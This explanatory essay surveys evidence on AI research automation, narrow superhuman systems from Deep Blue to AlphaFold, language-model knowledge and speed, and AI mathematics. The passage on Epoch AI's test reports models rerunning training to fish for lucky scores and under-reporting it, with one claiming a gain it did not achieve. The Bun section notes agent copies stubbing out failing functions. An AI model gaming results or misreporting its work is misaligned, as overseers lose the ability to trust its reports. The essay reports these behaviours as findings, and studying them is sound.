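Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery without people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and used two models that had never seen the paper describing the technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access, and had to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing one.

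Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance, although it claimed a gain in its write-up. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet mentioned them only in passing in the write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. A laboratory would have to check all such work, which would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

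Lack of ideas was not the only problem, since even models that tried the paper's own technique failed to rebuild it fully. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the paper, got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the technique, but gave up after several failed experiments.

The test has a demanding baseline, because Owen and Bye compared the models with a human project they already knew had succeeded. Most human researchers who tried to invent a training technique in 3,000 chip-hours would probably fail too. The test also covers only one discovery. Its results are compatible with METR's, because a model that does poor research on its own can still make a good researcher much faster.

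In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but the results suggest that the agents' engineering was ahead of their judgment, which is the order the AI Futures Project's model assumes.

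These tests may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October, however, its agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The March 2028 target is later than the AI Futures Project's new forecast for the SAR, though OpenAI may mean something different by "researcher".

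### Whether the loop sustains itself

Even a fully automated researcher might not set off an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expected very rapid progress, but argued that each advance takes more resources than the last and that ideas get harder to find.

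A simple model shows what a weak loop would do. Suppose each unit of progress makes another $r$ units possible, those lead to $r^2$ more, and so on. If $r$ is less than 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

A loop five to ten times too weak has an $r$ of 0.1 to 0.2, so it would increase progress by only 11 to 25%. If $r$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit.

Naam wrote in September, six weeks before METR's report came out, that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. In this model, a lasting 1.7-fold speed-up would correspond to an $r$ of about 0.41, well above Naam's range and well below 1. The conversion is rough, and $r$ would be higher if the speed-up were still growing. But it shows that AI can make AI research much faster without the process running away. Naam also acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

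Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings made him much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. After reading the report, he was convinced that the first stage was much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind less about the second, because a shortage of compute that hasn't yet held back a twofold speed-up could still hold back a larger one.

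### From AI research to everything else

The claim that a SAR would supply the rest also assumes that the step from SAR to TED-AI is short. Lifland and colleagues evidently think it could be, since they expect a SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI up to a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's report is no evidence for this step. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often grant that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that it can then get the data it needs from other fields.

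The strength of this objection depends on why a gap exists. If AI can't learn on the job because nobody has found the right method, a superhuman researcher could look for one using only computer experiments. But if AI is bad at running a hospital ward because few records show what good ward managers do all day, faster experiments on training methods won't create those records. Research could still help by producing an AI that needs fewer records, but that AI would have to wait for events on the ward, which happen at the same speed however clever the researcher is.

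AI might transform something other than research first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sets out three possible sequences. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents take on larger and larger tasks across many industries, and people learn by trial and error to manage roughly human-level agents before the intelligence explosion begins. In "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, which could leave them either better prepared for what follows or more misled.

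The fifth view most resembles the silent path, but it doesn't require AI's effects to stay modest until an SAR exists. By late 2026, there was no SAR, but AI had proved famous conjectures and rewritten very large programs, so its effects were no longer modest. Forethought had expected something like this because technologies rarely improve in large jumps and systems short of AGI would be capable enough to change a great deal. In the turbocharged economy, AI close to human level spreads widely before research is fully automated, nearly the reverse of the order in the fifth view.

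Forethought also argues that people can change the sequence by investing in some technologies sooner than others. AI companies are already doing this. The introduction to Naam's essay quotes a post reporting that Noam Brown of OpenAI ranked AI's ability to do AI research as the company's top priority by a wide margin, above models that sell. A superhuman researcher could come early because companies work so hard to build one, even if many other jobs would be easier for AI to learn.

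## What earlier narrow superhuman systems show, from calculators to AlphaFold

AI research is not the first job that has seemed to need a general intelligence. For decades, many people thought the same of chess.

In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. A year earlier, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He helped design a program that tried to think like a grandmaster, according to The Spokesman-Review's 1996 report *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

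In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He expected any program that could beat everyone to have general intelligence, so it might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

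Researchers later called such tasks AI-complete, meaning that only a system with general intelligence could do them. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", which describes the hardest problems in a large class. Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but nobody has a comparable proof that a task is AI-complete. People call a task AI-complete because they can't think of a way to do it without general intelligence, and they stop calling it that when someone finds one.

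### Calculators and checkers

Arithmetic was once skilled office work, and "computer" was a job title. The work was easy to automate because procedures such as long division are fixed and take no judgement. According to a 1996 report, the philosopher John Searle said that a machine beating people at chess mattered no more than a calculator beating them at sums. He also recalled getting a wrong answer from early calculators by dividing 10 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3, which gave 9.999999. Those calculators were superhuman at arithmetic but still made a mistake that a child would notice.

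Checkers is harder because a player has to choose between moves. In 1963, a program by Arthur Samuel won a single game against a capable player, and people exaggerated the result until some believed that checkers was "solved". *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) explains that solving it took another 44 years.

The checkers program Chinook looked ahead at possible moves, estimated which side was winning, and looked up the result once few enough pieces remained. In 1992 it narrowly lost to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later, so it remained unclear which was the better player. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

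Schaeffer and his colleagues then proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They worked backwards from the end of the game, starting with one piece on the board and going up to ten, and found the result of all 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions they had already solved. To show that a player can always avoid losing, they needed only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so the forward search covered about $10^{14}$ of the $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions, or one in five million.

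No possible player can beat the resulting checkers program, but it can't play chess, even though both games use the same board.

### Deep Blue

If each position allows $b$ moves, looking $d$ moves ahead means examining about $b^d$ positions. A method called alpha-beta search abandons a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line pointless. At best, this cuts the number to

$$b^{d/2}$$

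Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its 1997 match with Kasparov (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001), or about 23 billion in three minutes. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so this would be enough to look 13 moves ahead at best, counting each player's moves separately. In practice, Deep Blue looked about 12 moves ahead on every line and further on the most promising ones.

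Few games end within 12 moves, so Deep Blue also had to estimate who was ahead. It used a formula with over 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996, and Campbell and colleagues spent most of the time before the rematch improving the formula. They added some features to fix specific problems seen in the first match. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, using improvements its engineers had made rather than ones it had learned itself.

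The speed of the change surprised experts. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that after the first match he told his AI students computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, but they did so 15 months later. For some years afterwards, however, a strong player working with a chess program could still beat the program alone.

After the first match, Davis, a computer scientist, pointed out how limited Deep Blue's abilities were, even within chess. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". It couldn't explain checkmate or answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

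Hofstadter had already changed his mind about chess by then. He said in the 1996 report that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, just as people can fly without flapping wings. He thought music and literature were different because they required a soul. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the next "arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or filling in a tax return without getting audited.

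### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so a program searching at Deep Blue's speed could look fewer than nine moves ahead in three minutes. A worse problem was that nobody had found a good formula for judging a position, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. They improved the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, then used games from the improved version to train a second network to estimate who would win. During a match, AlphaGo concentrated on moves to which the first network gave a high probability. To judge the resulting positions, it combined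 the second network's estimates with the results of quickly playing out the rest of the game.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, a result people had thought was at least ten years away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

Its successor AlphaZero learned without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules and had it play against itself, starting with random moves. After four hours it was better at chess than Stockfish, a leading chess program, and the fully trained version didn't lose any of 100 games against it. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but it was much better at choosing which ones to examine.

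AlphaZero's four hours of training relied on 5,000 chips to play its practice games. One chip would have needed over two years to play them. People rarely get this much practice at anything. Self-play made it easy to get because AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength, and the rules determined who had won.

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong. AlphaZero's learning method was general, but the researchers trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that played chess couldn't play Go. Still, adapting Deep Blue to another game would have taken a great deal of engineering, while AlphaZero's method needed only the new rules and some hours of computing. Comparing only the finished programs would miss this progress, since Deep Blue and each copy of AlphaZero could play only one game.

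### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without self-play or a simple set of rules. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory could take months or years. Physicists know the laws that govern the folding, but simulating a whole protein usually takes far too much computing.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had published over five decades. It also gave the system the amino acid sequences of related proteins from other species. When the amino acids at two positions tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein, which is a strong clue to its shape.

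In 2020 AlphaFold entered a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind published the method in 2021.

"Superhuman" is an awkward word for AlphaFold, because hardly anyone could predict a protein's shape by hand. It is more useful to compare AlphaFold with laboratory work, since it could often replace months of experiments. But it predicted a single fixed shape, while many proteins move or have no fixed shape, and it couldn't reliably predict the effect of a small mutation. It also couldn't decide which protein was worth studying. Its success depended on 50 years of careful records of protein structures, and most kinds of work don't have comparable records.

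### Moravec's paradox and the shrinking list

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers like an adult but very hard to make them see and move like a one-year-old. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarises this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, as high-level reasoning needing relatively little computation compared with perception. In the match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo chose the moves, but one of its programmers, Aja Huang, placed the stones on the board.

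Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel easy because evolution has refined them for hundreds of millions of years and we do them without conscious effort. He thought people find abstract reasoning hard, even when the calculation behind it is simple, because it evolved recently. The effort a task takes us is therefore a poor guide to how much intelligence a machine needs for it.

Chess and Go were thought to be AI-complete until narrow programs mastered them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a complaint attributed to the computer scientist John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The complaint is only partly fair. If a program that can't explain checkmate beats the world champion, we can reasonably conclude that chess never needed general intelligence. But someone who draws the same conclusion about every task a machine masters will never accept any achievement as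 evidence of general intelligence.

Translation and conversation were also on the list, and AI came to do them well in a different way. The best translators are now language models trained on text about almost everything. This partly supports the people who called translation AI-complete, because they thought a good translator had to know a great deal about the world, and these models do. Those people were wrong if they also meant that such a system could do everything else a person can.

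### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A superhuman system can have serious weaknesses even within its own task. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs practised against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against themselves, and they could check how its network would respond to any position.

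The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead on points under the scoring rules KataGo used. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead.

This could seem like a technicality, so Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo lost over 95% of games even with enough lookahead to play far better than any person, and it still lost 72% when it examined ten million positions per move.

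The attackers were bad at Go, and amateurs could beat them. This makes it impossible to give all the players consistent ratings. In the Elo system, which ranks chess and Go players by a single number $R$, the probability that A beats B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The attacker wins 95% of its games against KataGo, so its rating would have to be about 500 points higher than KataGo's. KataGo's rating is far above any professional's, and a professional's is far above an amateur's. But the amateur beats the attacker, so the amateur would need both the lowest rating and the highest. If one number can't describe skill at a single board game, it is even less likely to describe intelligence.

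The test was harsher than anything a human champion faces, since nobody can play millions of practice games against an exact copy of a person. But once the attacker had found the trick, human experts learned it and consistently beat several superhuman programs without such a copy or a computer's help.

KataGo also couldn't detect that it kept losing the same way. Its weights were frozen, so it would be as vulnerable to the ring trick in the thousandth game as in the first. A person who lost two games to it would start watching for rings. Davis had made a similar point about Kasparov's victory in 1996. He wrote that Hofstadter was wrong about chess programs but right that a thinker needs to be able to step outside a problem and look at it from above. Kasparov had done this to find Deep Blue's weaknesses.

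Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-built positions that showed the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which used new versions of the ring trick.

How much such weaknesses matter depends on the task. A program that finds proofs can fail often, because a checker rejects the bad ones and a single success is enough. Weaknesses are more serious in a program that guards a bank's network, which must not fail even once while attackers look for an equivalent of the ring trick.

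### Whether language models follow the same pattern

Superhuman ability at a single task can clearly come before general human-level AI, and the game programs show that mastering one task needn't bring a system any closer to general ability. Chess programs kept improving for two decades after 1997 without learning to do unrelated tasks such as discussing poetry.

Language models may not follow this pattern, because one model does many tasks and a new version can improve at all of them. Morris and colleagues compared two Gemini models with people, measuring how far each model's scores were from the human average in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary.

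| Model | Competition mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above | 1.02 below |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above |

The weaker ability improved much more than the stronger one, and the gap between them shrank from about 3 standard deviations to 1.8. Morris and colleagues gave only two tests, and only to illustrate their method. Earlier models show a similar change. GPT-3 could handle complex language tasks in 2020 but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, and by 2026 its successors were proving famous conjectures.

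This doesn't establish that learning one ability improved the others. A company could train its model separately on mathematics and visual puzzles, and outsiders would see much the same result. Such a model would resemble a collection of AlphaZeros sharing one set of weights, and its skill at proofs would be little evidence that it could manage a project. If abilities carry over, mastering a hard task is much better evidence of general ability in a language model than it was in Deep Blue. Today's models are probably somewhere in between. Broad training clearly helps with translation, but agents that excel at coding can still have poor judgement.

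In 1996 Hofstadter took Deep Blue's success as a discovery about chess. In a later interview, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed it with the Go victories among the events that made him doubt his belief that machines were hundreds of years from rivalling the human mind. Both readings can be right, because each program was narrow but the methods were becoming more general.

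Chess programs beat the best human players without general intelligence, which people had said they would need. There may be a narrower way to do AI research too. This possibility weakens the objection that an automated AI researcher would have to be general, and so could not arrive before general human-level AI as forecast. But every narrow superhuman system so far has relied on exact rules, quick scoring or a large archive of correct answers, and AI research offers these for only some of its steps.

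## Breadth of knowledge and speed in language models

Language models also started from a narrow task that could be scored quickly and had a huge archive of examples. The model reads part of a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model's weights according to how much probability it gave the correct token. Almost any text can be used, so the archive includes much of what people have put online.

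Language models were better than people at predicting the next token before they were useful for much else. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse than even fairly small models of the time. The human baseline is weak because people don't practise predicting tokens, and the skill is almost useless by itself. But predicting well takes knowledge. A model can't reliably complete "the capital of Mongolia is" without having learned that the answer is Ulaanbaatar. Training on this one task therefore produced systems with some knowledge of nearly every subject.

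### What models know

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that models' factual knowledge is vastly broader than any individual's. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how valuable that breadth is.

Humanity's Last Exam is one of the broadest tests. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover over 100 subjects and require graduate-level expertise or very specialised knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports in its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* that Claude Fable 5 answered 55.5% of the text-only questions correctly.

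By October 2026, Artificial Analysis was using HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 64% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Both models got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but on the knowledge questions Opus 5.5 got only 58% and Astra 50%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Whether these scores are superhuman depends on who they are compared with. A person with degrees in two or three of the subjects would probably get most of the other questions wrong, but the people who wrote the questions should, as a group, get nearly all of them right. Human expertise is narrow even within science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, experts with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled people from other fields get only 34%, even with access to the web.

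Models also state falsehoods as facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall in fields such as law, health and business. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave the other 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it therefore gives a wrong answer to about

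$$\frac{12}{12+9} \approx 57\%$$

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4%, and LFM3-1.7B's is 8%, even though it is a tiny model that knows far less. So recognising gaps in one's knowledge is a different ability from having few gaps. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer whenever it is unsure.

More knowledge can come with more false recall. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that, among the questions it did not get right, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer 72.6% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also answered more questions correctly, but its extra mistakes cancelled out that gain, so the two models had the same net score.

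### Speed and copying

Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 4,600 words a minute, compared with about 100 for a fast typist. The model can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, which costs $8. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 52 hours to read that much.

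These figures make the model look faster than it is on hard tasks. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 takes nearly four minutes to start answering and 44 minutes to finish a typical task in Artificial Analysis's main index, at a cost of $26.54. It is one of the slowest models in the comparison because it uses much of its speed to reason at length.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. AI already has each of them to some extent.

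| Advantage | Present today | Still a prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Sensing and acting in the physical world at similar speeds |
| Faster internal processing | Reasoning at greater length, or along several lines at once | Doing the same reasoning many times faster |
| Larger memory | Memorising large parts of the internet | Keeping far more in working memory |
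| Independence from particular hardware | Running one model in many data centres | Moving to a different computer in the middle of a task |
| Exact copying | Starting and stopping identical copies as needed | Copying a system that has years of experience in a job |
| Sharing experience | Combining what many chips learn during training | Copies at work continuously teaching each other |

Extra processing measurably improves a model's results. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much. The last two advantages are less valuable while companies freeze their models' weights. A company can make a thousand copies of a model today, but they are more like a thousand able new hires than a thousand copies of its best employee.

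### Translating Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, and was tired of its crashes and memory leaks, many of which happened because the code released memory twice or not at all. Zig leaves this cleanup to the programmer, while Rust catches many of these mistakes before the program can run.

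Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Copies of Claude then worked out when the program should release each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the copies on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once, in groups of one writer, two reviewers who only looked for faults, and one fixer.

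The copies wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. They divided up about 16,000 errors that prevented the program from compiling, then ran Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new code 11 days after starting, once it passed every test. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

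The translation introduced 19 known bugs, which Sumner's team has fixed. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found evidence of this in his own installation.

Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and benefits if the comparison is impressive. But he wrote the first version of Bun himself in a year, so he knows the work. His estimate could even be low. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite that engineers expect to take nine months can easily take 18, because the original program keeps changing.

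If Sumner's estimate is right, one engineer would have needed three years, and the AI was faster by a factor of

$$\frac{3 \times 365}{11} \approx 100$$

Some of this came from the speed of each copy and some from the number of copies. The copies produced 690 million tokens. One copy of Fable 5.2 writing without a break would need 78 days to write them, about one-fourteenth of the engineer's three years. Dividing the writing among many copies cut the time to 11 days, a further factor of 7.

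This calculation overstates how much speed contributed, because a single copy would also have had to read code and wait for tests. If, at the opposite extreme, all 64 copies were busy for the whole 11 days, they would have done 704 days of work between them, and each would have been only about 1.6 times as fast as an engineer.

| Assumption | Gain from speed | Gain from copies |
|---|---|---|
| A copy's only work is writing | 14 times | 7 times |
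| All 64 copies are always busy | 1.6 times | 64 times |

The true split is somewhere in between. The copies weren't always busy, because Sumner's machine sometimes froze for minutes or ran out of disk space. Part of each copy's gain also comes from working through nights and weekends, which a person can't do.

Superhuman skill explains little of the gain. Sumner chose a translation that followed the original closely, and a good engineer could have done any part of it. But the project still needed a skilled model, because running sixty-four copies wouldn't have helped if they couldn't write correct Rust. When he began, Sumner didn't expect even Fable to succeed.

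Sumner also supplied some of the skill, in what Willison called "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". When copies of Claude began undoing each other's work, or replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones, he had Claude change the instructions.

The copies also read about 78 billion tokens, mostly text they had already read. A person reading day and night would need more than 400 years to read that much. Engineers who knew the code wouldn't have to reread it constantly, so the copies used part of their speed to make up for not remembering it.

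### Knowledge that goes unused

One of the 19 bugs shows how a model can fail to apply its knowledge. Programmers often add a check that some condition is true. Zig runs any instruction inside the check in every version of the program, but Rust has a kind of check that is removed, along with everything inside it, from the version users receive. Claude translated a Zig check almost word for word into this kind of Rust check. The instruction inside it also did something Bun needed, so the feature worked in testing but broke for users.

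Claude could almost certainly have explained this rule if Sumner had asked, since it is a basic fact about Rust. Most of the other bugs also came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. People who know both languages make such mistakes too, but knowing an enormous number of facts helps a model less if it doesn't use the relevant one when needed.

Professional work may have this problem on a larger scale. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files and requires them to find issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Tax rules are mostly public, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain all the failures. However, passing required meeting 95% of the grading standard, and we can't tell from the scores whether an agent forgot a rule, misread a file or made an arithmetic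 error.

Other failures have little to do with knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly every time. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers involved interpreting images.

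### The missing discoveries

In a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised so much human knowledge hadn't made a single discovery by connecting pieces of it. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that a treatment from one area of medicine might work in another.

The objection has force because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subjects. A hundred subjects make

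$$\frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4950$$

pairs. Someone trained in two of them is well placed to find connections in only one pair, while a model with expert knowledge of all 100 could look for connections in every pair. If knowledge were all it took, models should have been making discoveries by 2023.

AI proved several famous conjectures in 2026, so it is no longer true that language models have discovered nothing. Genewein and colleagues also mention groups of AI agents that develop competing ideas for new uses of existing drugs, which is similar to Patel's example.

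But Patel was right that breadth of knowledge wasn't enough for discoveries. On the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, scores for general knowledge hardly rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while scores for mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning rose greatly. Models therefore had most of the knowledge years before the discoveries, which came after their reasoning improved. This timing is consistent with reasoning having been the missing ability, but a comparison of two models can't prove it.

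A model also doesn't search for connections between subjects unless someone instructs it to. Even then, suggesting a connection is much faster than checking it. A model can propose thousands of new uses for drugs in an afternoon, but testing one on patients may take years.

### Speed and quality

A critic could accept these results but argue that breadth and speed are only quantity, since a library contains more facts than any person and people don't consider it intelligent. Companies can also increase recall by building larger models. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis found a strong link between size and recall among models with downloadable weights.

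Unlike a library, a language model can use the information it contains, so the comparison between them fails. If intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it, then a system that can use its knowledge in more fields is more intelligent. Speed also matters when a goal has a deadline, since a correct diagnosis can come too late to help the patient. But only knowledge that the system can apply counts, so the tax assignments are better evidence of intelligence than a recall test.

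Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed from quality. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, as people are smarter than chimpanzees and don't just think faster.

How far speed can substitute for quality depends on the work. Bun's code came in 1,448 files, so more copies could finish it sooner. Chess is much less favourable, because the number of positions multiplies with every move. With about 35 legal moves in each position, a program that becomes a thousand times faster can look at most

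$$2\log_{35} 1000 \approx 3.9$$

moves further ahead. Better judgement can easily outweigh that, as it did when AlphaZero beat Stockfish. Choosing a research question is probably more like chess than like translating Bun, because each choice leads to many others.

Under Bostrom's definition, a speed superintelligence can't arrive before general human-level AI, because it must be able to do everything a human mind can do. Today's models are far faster than people at some tasks, but making them even faster wouldn't turn them into a speed superintelligence while they lack other human abilities. Bostrom thought a speed superintelligence could eventually build a quality superintelligence. A model without that generality might also help people build one if it were very fast at AI research and its judgement were good enough for the extra speed to be useful.

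## Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest example of AI outdoing the best people in an important field before reaching general human-level ability. The companies whose models proved famous conjectures in 2026 still had no model that could reliably complete simulated office work.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This earned a gold-medal score, but some of the teenagers scored higher. By August 2026, Claude had found a new research result while working unsuccessfully on the Riemann hypothesis at Anthropic's request. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude raised the best lower bound on a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, and that Anthropic did not expect the techniques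 to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

In September, an internal Anthropic model translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into the programming language Lean, according to Xena's blog post *FLT* (2026). In the same month, an OpenAI model settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for a moving fluid can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the computing cost at about $15 million or more and noted that the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

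### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function's nontrivial zeros all lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. The further a zero is from that line, the more the number of primes below $x$ can differ from the predicted number.

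Until October 2026, nobody had ruled out zeros in any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edge. An internal OpenAI model then proved that none has a real part above 7/8, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, this limits the error in the prime count to about

$$x^{7/8}$$

and the full hypothesis limits it to about $x^{1/2}$. There are roughly $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. The OpenAI result allows an error of about 5% in that count, while the hypothesis allows one part in 18 billion.

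Levent Alpöge chose the approach that led to the full proof. Mathematicians already had a proof of an analogous hypothesis in a different setting, where functions take the place of whole numbers, and Sergei Stepanov had found a simple method for it. To count $N$ points, Stepanov built a polynomial of degree $D$ that vanishes at all of them, and vanishes $m$ times over at each. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so

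$$N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

A larger multiplicity $m$ gives a better bound. The usual way to get a high multiplicity is to differentiate, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a fuller one where he thought they might work again. There they found a way to imitate a multiplicity of 2. They could imitate higher multiplicities by chaining many copies of a construction called a theta lift, which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes and their powers up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$. The argument then moved into a branch of number theory that Alpöge says he hasn't mastered, and Claude took the lead. The earliest steps date from 6 October, so the work took about six weeks.

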